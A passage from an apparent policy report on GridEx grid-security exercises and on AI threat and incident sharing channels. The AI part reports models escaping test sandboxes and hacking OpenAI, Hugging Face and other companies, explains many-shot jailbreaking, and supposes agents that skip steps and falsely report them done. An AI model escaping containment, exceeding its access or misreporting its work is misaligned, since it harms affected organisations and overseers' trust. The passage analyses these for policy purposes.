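In Minnkota's exercise, attackers went after power lines with chainsaws, as real attackers had done. About 30 of the players came from the smaller cooperatives that Minnkota supplies, and some of the visiting cooperatives could tell the others about attacks and emergencies they had been through. The county emergency management office, a state intelligence center, MISO and the Grand Forks Air Force Base also took part. The county's staff were in the building, whereas in earlier exercises, Allard said,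 players might have announced that they would call the county and then not called.

In the tabletop scenario, several drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power plant, the outdoor equipment that connects the plant to the grid. Operators then had to cut off many customers to keep supply and demand in balance. The scenario exposed a legal problem as much as a technical one. US law treats a drone like any other aircraft and allows very few exceptions to the ban on interfering with it. NERC's spokesperson told Utility Dive that utilities can therefore act against a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". Utilities can't fix this problem through practice, so it is a suitable topic for a tabletop that includes government officials.

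RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) noted that the scenario also included the military. NERC's conclusions, excerpted in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, call for defence installations and the industry to reach a shared understanding of how reliable the installations' power supply needs to be. A base commander and a utility may have very different ideas about how quickly power should be restored.

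### Smaller versions for smaller utilities

By 2023, GridEx had become too big for some of the organisations it was meant to help. Some utilities could put more than 20 people on their planning teams, while others had one planner who also did five other jobs. Sythe told ArmorText that such planners would look at the E-ISAC's "mountain of materials" and understandably decline to take part. For 2025, the E-ISAC added two simpler options.

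GridEx-in-a-Box is a shortened live exercise. It has two brief scenarios, one about physical security and one about cybersecurity, each with an abbreviated event list. A planner picks the ready-made injects that suit the utility. The other option is a tabletop package with slides and facilitator notes, which one person can run with little preparation, in a meeting room or online. It is separate from the executives' event, and a utility of any size can use it. Graham, the security and compliance chief of Basin Electric, a large cooperative based in North Dakota, pointed out in *GridEx VIII* that utilities could still use these materials if they had missed the November dates.

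In *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill*, NRECA, the trade association for rural cooperatives, describes how it made participation even easier by turning the materials into a five-hour online exercise. A fictional utility, Uncanny Valley REA, worked through the attack while others watched. More than twice as many cooperatives joined as in 2023.

The simpler formats leave out some of what makes the full exercise valuable. A single facilitator with a slide deck can find out whether colleagues know the emergency plan, but probably not whether the neighbouring utility would respond to a call. Watching a fictional company make decisions is easier still, but gives participants less practice in making their own. Still, a utility with one overworked planner would realistically have run no exercise otherwise, and if it finds the tabletop useful, it may try something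 harder two years later.

GridEx IX is due in 2027. NERC published its report on the 2025 exercise on 2 March 2026, and the American Public Power Association (APPA) noted that the report included improvements planned for the next exercise. Registration had opened by 19 October 2026, when Gate 15's *E-ISAC’s Jesse Sythe on GridEx, Resilience, Fromage, and MTV!* (2026) linked to it. Details of the plot are unlikely to appear early, since Sythe was careful to avoid spoilers before GridEx VIII to keep the scenario a surprise for players.

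### Why organisations take part

NERC doesn't require anyone to play, and playing takes a lot of staff time. Minnkota's staff spent roughly 200 working days on the two-day exercise, not counting the ten months of planning. Yet more than 370 organisations took part in 2025, so they must see some benefit.

Utilities take part in GridEx partly because they have to do some of this work anyway. CIP-008, the standard that requires them to report certain cyber incidents, also requires them to test their incident response plans at least once every 15 calendar months. CIP-003, which covers less critical sites, requires a test every 36 months. Graham wrote that GridEx can help meet both requirements. But GridEx takes place only every 24 months, so it can't satisfy CIP-008 by itself. A utility that used the November 2023 exercise as its test would have needed another by the end of February 2025, nine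 months before the next GridEx. Graham suggested using GridEx-in-a-Box or the tabletop package in the years between.

Control-room operators can also earn credit towards the continuing education they need to keep their NERC certification. Figuli offered operators in PJM's region up to about 16 hours for the two days, provided they took part in every activity and had no other duties. The condition matters because an operator who keeps leaving to deal with real work misses the part of the exercise that depends on sustained pressure. People with other professional certifications, in fields such as IT and physical security, could get a certificate of participation through SANS, though it didn't count towards the NERC hours.

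These credits reduce the burden of taking part, but they reward attendance, and a utility can satisfy the testing rule with an easy scenario as well as a hard one. Using GridEx for compliance also weakens the privacy that makes it attractive, because a company that claims the exercise as its CIP-008 test must be able to show auditors that the test took place. A cautious compliance manager might keep that record short or choose injects the company is likely to handle well.

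The stronger reason to take part is that the organisation keeps most of the benefit. If Pine River discovers that its emergency phone list is two years out of date, it can correct the list. Free-riding is therefore a much smaller problem than in information sharing, although companies that want to practise together still need their neighbours to join.

Minnkota's players wrote more than 80 "Aha!" cards about things to improve. Allard found many of them "very achievable", such as better documentation and clearer criteria for decisions. A company could have found some of these mundane problems by reading its own plans carefully, but people rarely do that without a deadline, such as an upcoming exercise with a hundred colleagues and an air force base.

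How much an organisation gets out of the exercise seems to depend on its leaders. Sythe told ArmorText that the companies that learned and improved the most after the 2023 exercise were those whose chief executives had committed staff and money to it. Some chief executives even let their planners make deepfakes of them for use as injects. Sythe's observation is plausible because planners need leaders' support for some tests, such as whether the finance department will obey a fake video of the chief executive. However, it also fits the E-ISAC's interest in getting executives to spend more on GridEx, and companies with committed leaders may improve faster whether or not they play.

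## What GridEx has found and what changed afterwards

A utility that plays GridEx can see which of its plans failed. Everyone else has to rely on the report NERC publishes after each exercise, which contains participation figures, recommendations and the results of a survey of players. These reports give a good idea of what worries the industry, but they don't show whether utilities are getting better at handling an attack.

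### Who takes part

NERC has counted the participating organisations since the first exercise, although changes in the exercise make some of the counts hard to compare.

| Exercise | Year | Organisations | What affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx I | 2011 | About 75 | Cyberattacks only |
| GridEx II | 2013 | 234 | First exercise with physical attacks |
| GridEx III | 2015 | 364 | |
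| GridEx IV | 2017 | 450 | |
| GridEx V | 2019 | 526 | |
| GridEx VI | 2021 | 293 | Took place during the pandemic |
| GridEx VII | 2023 | 252 | Only E-ISAC members could register |
| GridEx VIII | 2025 | More than 370 | Two simpler formats available |

Participation grew about sevenfold by 2019, then fell by more than half over the next four years. The 2023 figure was the lowest since 2013, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report*. The pandemic probably explains much of the drop in 2021. The limit on registration may have removed some suppliers and government offices from the 2023 count, even if they still took part in a utility's exercise. But some of the decline was probably real, since small utilities were telling the E-ISAC that the full exercise took too much work to plan.

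The recovery in 2025 is also hard to interpret. SecurityWeek reported a 70 per cent rise in participation by small and medium-sized utilities, and attributed the overall growth partly to the new formats. The total may therefore include both a cooperative that spent an afternoon on the tabletop slides and a company that put a hundred people through two days of simulated attacks. Even with the easier options, there was only about one participant for every five E-ISAC member or partner organisations.

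NERC also breaks down the 2025 participants by state and province. RTO Insider noted that NERC counts a company operating in several states under the state where it has its headquarters, so the breakdown doesn't reliably show where on the grid companies have practiced responding to an attack.

### Where the figure of 15,487 players comes from

NERC estimated that 15,487 people played in GridEx VII. Seventy organisations told NERC in a survey how many players they had, and NERC multiplied their average by the 252 organisations that had registered. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* gave the number as "more than 15,000", and RTO Insider reported that individual participation had grown even though fewer organisations took part.

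The estimate implies an average of about 61.5 players per organisation, so the 70 organisations that gave figures had about 4,300 between them. The other 11,200 players come from applying that average to the 182 organisations that gave no figure. The estimate is right only if those organisations were, on average, as large and as committed as the ones that answered.

The 182 organisations may well have been smaller, because a utility with a big planning team is more likely to keep a list of players and fill in the survey afterwards. If they had 20 players each, the total for 2023 would be about 7,900. In 2019, NERC reported more than 7,000 players from 526 organisations, or roughly 13 each. At that average, the 2023 total would be about 6,700, and fewer people would have taken part than in 2019.

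The average is also sensitive to a few very large companies. A single utility that reported 1,000 players would account for 3,600 of the 15,487, because NERC's method in effect counts each answer 3.6 times. NERC could have avoided some of this distortion by estimating large and small utilities separately, or by requiring a head count from each organisation before letting it register for the next exercise.

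### Few players called anyone outside the industry

Only 82 of the 252 organisations answered any part of the survey. The median respondent coordinated with two outside partners during the exercise, and 7 per cent (about six organisations, if all 82 answered that question) coordinated with a water utility. No state energy office registered, although these offices help plan for fuel shortages and advise governors in an energy emergency.

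A median of two partners is low for the GridEx VII scenario. A utility that played it out fully would have needed to speak to the police about the gunmen, a telephone company about the bombed site, fuel suppliers about diesel, its reliability coordinator about the state of the grid, and neighbouring utilities about spare transformers. Most respondents must have imagined or skipped some of these conversations. The true median could be even lower, because organisations that answer surveys are probably also more diligent about involving outsiders.

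The missing partners matter because people tend to make optimistic assumptions about organisations they don't run. Suppose Pine River Electric's exercise includes a call to the local water company, which needs electricity for its pumps. If the water company isn't taking part, a Pine River employee plays its manager and says that the pumps have a backup generator and enough diesel for three days, and the exercise continues. A real manager might have said that the company relies on a daily delivery from the same fuel supplier that Pine River uses for its repair trucks. Neither company would learn from its own emergency plan that they share a supplier.

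GridEx VII therefore tested how electric utilities cope when they expect other industries to be in trouble. It was a much weaker test of whether the industries could cope together. Some places may still have held good joint exercises, and a state energy office might have joined a local utility's exercise without registering. But because 7 per cent of survey respondents dealt with a water utility, the exercise can't show much about how water and electricity failures would affect each other across a continent.

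NERC recognised part of the problem and, after GridEx VII, recommended that reliability coordinators and senior staff at large utilities brief state officials on their emergency plans. PJM invited state agencies to its kick-off meeting for the 2025 exercise, which is consistent with that advice. The E-ISAC's chief executive said that gas, water and telecommunications companies took part in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. That is progress, but it would be more useful to know what share of utilities communicated with a real water company during the exercise.

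### What NERC has recommended

Communications are a recurring theme in GridEx findings. After the 2019 and 2021 exercises, NERC called for closer coordination with communications companies and the gas industry. The 2023 executive tabletop of leaders from 75 organisations produced more specific proposals, including backup voice and data links between control centres.

Daily Energy Insider described the extra links as one of the most expensive recommendations, and NERC suggested a cheaper version. Control centers normally exchange a huge number of measurements, but operators need only some of them to keep the grid stable for a few days. A backup link could carry just those, such as the loading on the most important lines and the output of the largest plants. Engineers would have to agree on the list beforehand, because it would be hard to negotiate after the main link had failed.

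Another proposal from 2023 dealt with long outages of the electricity markets. In much of North America, grid operators run auctions that determine which power plants operate and what they earn. If an attack disables the market software, operators can still order plants to run, but the plants' owners have to buy fuel without knowing what they will be paid. Owners might tolerate that for a day, but NERC wanted better operating arrangements for outages lasting weeks.

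The question of which customers should get power back first also recurs. It came up over gas facilities in the 2023 tabletop, and again in 2025 in NERC's recommendation on defence installations. ThreatBeat reproduces two other recommendations from 2025. One is that reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council should make sure they can still coordinate in a large emergency, and the other is that the American and Canadian governments should identify technology that utilities can legally use against drones.

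These proposals are sensible, but what GridEx finds depends partly on what its designers put in the scenario. The 2023 scenario included a loss of communications, and players found that they needed better backups. The 2025 scenario included drones at a nuclear plant's switchyard, and players wanted clearer rules on drones. Industry volunteers help write the scenarios, so a recommendation may partly reflect worries they already had. Findings that the designers did not plan are more informative, such as two organisations each assuming that the other would make the call.

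### From recommendation to action

After GridEx VII, Cancel told reporters that the lessons would be worthless unless organisations acted on them, according to Daily Energy Insider. The executives from the tabletop met again in late March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations, and the E-ISAC began to prepare an action plan. Cancel said several companies had already started to implement some of the proposals, but warned that "these recommendations require resources, they require funding". NERC does not make GridEx recommendations binding, so a company can agree with one without funding it.

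NERC had direct control over one of the fixes. It runs a hotline for reliability coordinators in the United States and Canada, and in the 2023 scenario the coordinators lost the facility that hosts it. NERC said it would improve the hotline's backup. An exercise ought to work this way, with players finding a specific weakness and its owner promising to fix it. The improvement is still only a promise, but NERC could check it by shutting down the primary facility without warning in a later exercise and timing how long the coordinators take to reach each other.

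The proposal for a satellite phone directory was more tentative. The directory would let the executives on the Coordinating Council reach one another if ordinary networks failed. Listing numbers for the council's 27 members would be a small task, but NERC recommended only that the E-ISAC evaluate the platforms, procedures and likely cost. The E-ISAC could therefore follow the recommendation without creating a directory.

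Two years later, the 2025 exercise again led NERC to ask for better communication in a large emergency, this time between the council and the reliability coordinators. The hotline connects the coordinators to one another, not to the council, so the new request doesn't prove that the work on the hotline failed. But it suggests that NERC had been repairing individual links without making sure that everyone who needed to talk in a crisis could. The GridEx VIII objective on documenting backup communications, which SANS published before the exercise, seems meant to address this, since it covered regional, national and international levels.

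The most substantial result of GridEx is probably the Cyber Mutual Assistance program, through which companies lend each other computer specialists after a cyberattack. The Coordinating Council developed it in response to earlier exercises, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx unites electric power industry, government to strengthen energy grid security training*. By the 2019 exercise, its members served about 80 per cent of US electricity customers and 75 per cent of gas customers. GridEx may not be the only cause, since a cyberattack that blacked out part of Ukraine a few weeks after the 2015 exercise gave executives another reason to act. Coverage doesn't show how many specialists a company would lend if it feared the same attackers might target it next.

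New US drone rules show the risk of giving GridEx too much credit. The annual US defence act became law in December 2025, a month after GridEx VIII. It widened domestic powers to counter drones and created a framework for state and local police to detect, track and stop credible threats. Lawmakers had almost certainly reached the same concern about drones independently of the exercise, since Congress usually takes more than a month to write a defence act and NERC did not publish its recommendations until March 2026.

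The law also leaves much of the problem utilities described unsolved. A company that spots a drone over a substation still has to find a police officer with the right equipment before the drone does any damage. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told Utility Dive that it wanted companies themselves to be able to intercept drones in their airspace. Players in GridEx VIII had complained that different agencies gave a "variety of guidance" on which laws apply to detecting drones and which technologies companies may use, a more basic problem that the agencies could fix without Congress.

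Other changes are easier to trace. APPA reported that the E-ISAC created its two simpler formats because NERC wanted more Canadian participants and an exercise that more kinds of organisation could manage. Participation by small utilities and Canadian organisations then rose. This is the clearest sequence from a finding to an action to a measurable result, but higher participation doesn't show that the grid is safer. After a GridEx exercise, ISO New England, which coordinates the grid in six states, planned to improve its 21-day forecast of energy shortages, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx*. That change might matter more in practice, because a better forecast would be useful in a cold winter even without an attack.

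### Does it improve the response to a real attack?

People close to GridEx are confident that it helps the industry prepare. RTO Insider reported that in 2022, officials from NERC and the federal government said the previous year's exercise had helped the industry prepare for the threats it faced. Brian Harrell, then a senior infrastructure security official at the Department of Homeland Security, told HSToday that the industry had "routinely made improvements" based on GridEx. These officials know the industry well, but NERC runs the exercise, and Harrell had earlier worked on security at NERC. They were also describing preparations, not a real emergency that went better because people had practised.

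Cyber Storm, a federal exercise that covers many industries, has the same limitation. More than 2,000 people took part in March 2022. CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After-Action Report* (2022) credits the previous exercise with "success and momentum", but CISA organised both exercises and wrote the report. Agencies should review their own exercises because they know what they were trying to achieve, but they are not well placed to prove that the exercises were worthwhile.

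Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research center that works on grid security, offers evidence from outside NERC. Its presentation *Does practice make perfect?* draws lessons from full-scale exercises in which cybersecurity staff and power operators work together to detect an attack and restore electricity. The laboratory found that these exercises expose gaps in how people carry out even good plans under pressure. This supports the idea that a realistic exercise can find problems a company would miss by reading its plan. It doesn't show that participants do better in a later attack, or that GridEx, where many organisations only talk through their response, exposes as much as a full-scale exercise.

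Stronger evidence is hard to get because GridEx rehearses an attack that North America has never suffered. Smaller attacks could still provide some, such as the shooting at two substations in Moore County in December 2022. It came a year after GridEx VI, and GridEx had included physical attacks since 2013. Investigators could ask the people who responded which decisions they had practised, and whether they had changed any procedure because of an exercise. If they had, that would be evidence of a benefit, though only for one utility. A fast restoration alone would be weak evidence, because utilities also replace damaged equipment quickly after storms.

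Comparing the utilities that take part with those that don't would also be misleading, because better-prepared companies are probably more likely to take part. The simpler formats would allow a fairer test. The E-ISAC could recruit 60 small utilities that want to use GridEx-in-a-Box, choose 30 at random to use it this year and ask the others to wait. Six months later, it could give all 60 the same short, unannounced drill and measure how long each took to recognise the attack and warn its neighbours. This would show whether practice changes behaviour for more than a few weeks, though not how well the utilities would cope with a continent-wide blackout.

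### An exercise nobody can fail

NERC depends on utilities to describe their own performance, and most of them didn't answer the 2023 survey. An organisation embarrassed by its performance in the two-day exercise has good reason to stay silent, so the lessons in NERC's reports may come mainly from the companies that coped well. NERC asks participants for their views before publishing, which helps it correct misunderstandings but doesn't reveal failures that nobody mentions.

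Another weakness is that the attackers are scripted. If Pine River disconnects part of its network, a real intruder might switch to another route, but a scripted one carries on to the next inject unless the local planner has time to improvise. Sythe's defence of the scenarios' realism doesn't answer this objection, since a realistic event can still come from an opponent who never reacts. GridEx does give some players more to do than read messages. In one exercise, cybersecurity staff had to examine suspicious files and other traces of an attack, and according to HSToday some called the material "truly challenging". That is encouraging, although players can enjoy difficult work like this without getting better at it.

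A pass mark would probably do more harm than good, although it would make the results easier to compare. Local planners choose how hard their exercise is, so they could make it easier to get a good score. Companies would also worry about auditors asking to see a bad score. The E-ISAC could avoid most of this by giving every organisation the same inject and asking it to time its own response, for example from the first suspicious login to the first call to the control room. Each company could keep its time private and send the E-ISAC an anonymous copy. If the typical time didn't fall over two or three exercises, NERC would have a good reason to change how GridEx works.

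## How AI companies share threat and incident information today

AI has no equivalent of the E-ISAC. Companies that build and use AI instead have a few voluntary channels, each covering part of what the E-ISAC does. Six large developers share information among themselves through an industry body. Any company can report an AI-related cyberattack to CISA. In August 2026, a coalition of technology firms proposed a third channel, for accidents involving AI agents. The US government has opened a clearinghouse for software flaws and has been planning an ISAC for AI since July 2025.

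### The Frontier Model Forum

The largest developers began sharing formally in March 2025, when every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, signed a voluntary agreement. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what to share and what legal protection it needed, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

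The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. "Capabilities of concern" are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Capabilities are the most sensitive of the three, because a developer that reports one may reveal its next product as well as a weakness, a risk that a utility doesn't face when it reports a break-in. The Frontier Model Forum therefore restricts how recipients can use the information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards and testing models for dangerous abilities, all limited to safety and security. These limits must be hard to enforce, because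 an engineer who learns that a rival's model has become good at something can't forget it when she returns to her ordinary work.

The Forum also says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which was one of the electricity industry's main worries in 2002. Outsiders can't verify this. The forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so nobody outside can tell whether or how the members enforce it.

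The Forum had already tried passing one company's findings to the others before it announced the agreement. It helped notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and it did the same with OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. Competitors have reason to want such findings. For example, the "many-shot" jailbreaking that Anthropic described in 2024 worked on several companies' models. An attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real question, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

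Since then, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on "dual-use" prompts, questions that either a legitimate researcher or a would-be attacker might ask. It credits the sharing with concrete security improvements at member firms. That is plausible, but the Forum doesn't say how many reports members made or which improvements followed.

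Gordon and colleagues' model predicts that firms will take information and give none. This is easier to prevent in a group of six than among the E-ISAC's 1,900 organisations, because six companies that deal with each other all the time will soon notice a member that only listens. But a bank or hospital running a member's model hears nothing directly. The Forum chose a narrow scope to get information to the teams that can build a defense. It plans to pilot sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

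### CISA's playbook

Companies outside the Forum can report to the government. In January 2025, CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which drew on two tabletop exercises with industry. It explains how firms that supply, develop or use AI can report AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between CISA and private companies. Firms can use its checklists to describe what happened, which AI system was involved and what technical evidence they have. CISA can then combine the report with other information and warn other agencies and companies under the Traffic Light Protocol.

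A 2025 espionage campaign illustrates why reports from AI developers could be valuable. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude model to carry out most of the campaign, which targeted about 30 organisations, with people only supervising. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that Anthropic's own monitoring caught the attack. A victim's logs could show an intrusion, but probably not that the same AI system was attacking dozens of other organisations. Anthropic could see that from the attackers' accounts, and it notified the targets and the authorities.

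Companies that share information are protected mainly by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress has repeatedly renewed for short periods. As CNAS points out, the administration's approach to AI security relies heavily on the collaboration that this law makes possible. CISA doesn't seem to have published a count of the reports it has received under the playbook, so it's hard to say whether the playbook changed anyone's behavior. The agency also has fewer people to act on reports than when it wrote the playbook.

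### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A series of accidents led to the newest proposal. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said an autonomous agent had reached its production systems and accessed some internal datasets and service credentials (Mercer 2026, in *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*). Anthropic's models also escaped a test environment and hacked other companies.

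On 4 August, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance, which Nvidia had launched a week earlier, already had more than 120 members. Hugging Face, one of the victims, helped write the draft, along with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, warn the organisations affected, and look for safeguards that keep failing in the same way. It could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for anyone to use.

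Membership would be voluntary, but members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines.

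| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Under the draft, a model's belief that its target was only a simulation "may explain an incident" but doesn't remove the company's duty to report it. This is a sensible rule, since the owner of a hacked server suffers the same damage whatever the model believed. It also means companies don't have to establish what the model believed before deciding whether to report.

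SAFE members would preserve evidence including prompts, the agent's actions, its permissions and the versions of the model and its safeguards. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. He also said that SAFE was modeled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system. The two comparisons don't fit together very well, because NASA's system relies mainly on accounts written by pilots and others. The aviation regulator also waives some penalties for people who report promptly. SAFE would ask for much more evidence and offers no such concession.

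According to Axios, the draft contains no formal safe harbor for companies that disclose something damaging. The alliance is relying on security professionals' existing habit of sharing information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback". But companies risk little by supporting an exchange that doesn't exist yet. Their lawyers may be less supportive once there is something embarrassing to report, particularly because the draft envisages a published report after 30 days. The E-ISAC removes a utility's name before it distributes a warning widely, whereas a public account of an AI accident might identify the company even without naming it. Government agencies could also attend as "non-controlling observers", which might worry a company that one of those agencies could penalise.

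A bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If they stay out of SAFE, the exchange might learn about the next escape only from the victim. Hugging Face could describe what an agent did inside its network, but only the company running the agent has the prompts and records that explain why it went there, and a company outside SAFE would not have agreed to share them.

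SAFE has produced no shared findings yet. It was still a proposal in September 2026, when the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over governance of the alliance (THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026)). The move should help persuade Nvidia's competitors that Nvidia won't control the results. SAFE's proposed membership is much broader than the Forum's and includes deployers, cloud providers, researchers and infrastructure operators. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* already lists Visa, Siemens and Uber among the alliance's partners, so SAFE could hear from companies that use AI as well as those that make it.

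### The government's AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. The plan gave the task jointly to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cybersecurity Dive noted that this would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. A private body unconnected to the government's project already uses the name AI-ISAC.

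By February 2026, the project was at the draft memo stage. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the government was still considering several options and he knew of no launch date. He didn't want to duplicate what private groups were doing, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He also wanted to get the center right so that companies wouldn't feel the need to set up a parallel group later. Six months later, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE. The government appears not to have opened its own center since.

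The US government did open an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse." Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form it in consultation with security agencies (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order doesn't mention the AI-ISAC, and it lets AI companies and infrastructure operators decide whether to take part in the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, checks that they are real, and decides which to fix first. Coordination is useful because AI models can find flaws much faster than the people who maintain the software can repair them, and several companies might otherwise spend their time on the same flaw.

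The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, slightly late, on 14 July. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, and suppliers of open-source software take part. CyberScoop reported that it had already begun to receive vulnerability information and prioritise patches. It would be more informative to know how many flaws companies had fixed before anyone exploited them.

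The order also created a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials may share their assessments of a model's hacking abilities with developers. Both sides could learn a lot about what a model can do before it is released, but the order sets up no channel for reporting what goes wrong afterwards.

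Incident reporting has since moved to another body. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Cybersecurity Dive, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). One of its three subcommittees covers incident reporting and response. Mercer, citing Reuters, writes that on 12 November the task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents, and how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. No decision was announced.

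CISA was still missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force in November. Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency (*As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, 2026). CISA wrote the government's only guide to voluntary reporting of AI cyber incidents and has worked with ISACs for years, so leaving it out seems to waste that experience.

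### Whether AI needs its own center

The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, made the most direct case against an AI-ISAC in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or customized malware. It also argued that the existing centers know their own sectors and already discuss AI threats with their members and with one another. If the government has intelligence about AI-driven attacks, the IT-ISAC reasoned, it can already share it with them.

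The IT-ISAC has an interest in this argument, since a new center might compete with it for members and attention. The argument is still a good one for attacks that use AI. A hospital that receives a convincing fake voicemail needs advice on protecting a hospital, and the health sector's center can provide that better than a new organisation could. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, took a similar position in an August 2026 open letter on AI-enabled attacks, which asked governments to strengthen existing threat intelligence partnerships (Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*).

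Trust also takes a long time to build. Denise Anderson, who leads the health sector's center, recalled at a conference in 2026 that banks were at first reluctant to put their names to what they told the financial center, which discouraged others from sharing. She said members contributed more once they could see who was contributing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). A new AI center would have to go through this stage too. Her account also complicates the usual case for anonymity, because hiding a company's name from regulators may encourage it to share, but hiding it from other members may not.

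The comparison with phishing doesn't hold when the AI system itself fails. Unlike phishing, a model has a developer, and a hospital can't repair a fault in a model that the developer runs. If a bank, a hospital and a power company each report the same model's odd behavior to a different ISAC, each center has only one report, and the developer may not belong to any of them. The centers could solve this by pooling their reports. The council that links them was considering a cross-sector working group on AI, but the group's stated purpose was to exchange advice on using the technology responsibly.

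The United States could also designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report that urged this, with CISA as the lead agency, to protect models and data centers from cascading cyberthreats. An AI-ISAC would then resemble the E-ISAC much more closely, since it would have an identifiable industry and a federal partner. But the designation would naturally focus on developers and data centers, and could easily leave out the companies that deploy the models.

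In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman argued for an AI threat fusion center. She started from the government's decision on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. Anthropic restored access at the end of the month after an agreement with the government. Hersman thought the two sides had played a "pickup game", making up the rules as they went because they had no shared facts and no routine way to exchange them.

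She was more worried about biological weapons than about the next cyberattack. Companies see so many cyberattacks that they know roughly how they work, and there are channels for sharing unclassified information about them. Cases of people using AI to develop biological weapons are rare, and what governments know about who is trying is highly classified. There is no established mechanism for sharing that information with AI developers, so a company could spend years guarding against the wrong kind of user. Several think tanks have made related proposals. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the government to designate a single "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks.

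CRISP is the closest equivalent in the electricity industry. Its early warning about Volt Typhoon supports Hersman's case, but Clark's complaint about missing detail would probably apply more strongly to intelligence on biological weapons, because that would be even harder to declassify.

The larger obstacle, which Hersman herself identified, is low trust between the government and AI developers. If a developer tells a fusion center about a jailbreak, and another part of the government can use that information to take its product off the market, the developer's lawyers will react as utilities' lawyers do to the E-ISAC. They will have more reason to, because NERC can fine a utility but doesn't usually make it stop selling electricity.

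### Failures without an attacker

All these proposals, like most existing channels, mainly deal with hostile people, but many AI failures involve no attacker. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a British traffic camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a license plate, which led officials to fine an unrelated driver. Conversely, the article warns that the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents lacks some of the information security teams need, which could stop them from adopting it.

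A failure would matter much more if, after a developer updated its model, agents built on it sometimes skipped a step in a long task and reported that they had done it. A bank's agent might miss a fraud check, a hospital's might miss a patient's allergy, and a power company's might fail to record that a line is out of service. Nobody would have broken in, and each agent would have been authorized to do its job. The table compares this failure with three other events, based on public information about each channel's scope.

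| Event | Frontier Model Forum | CISA's playbook | Gold Eagle | SAFE (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals discover a jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Unclear | If it leads to an incident or a near miss |
| A model finds a flaw in widely used software | Only if the ability itself is a concern | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
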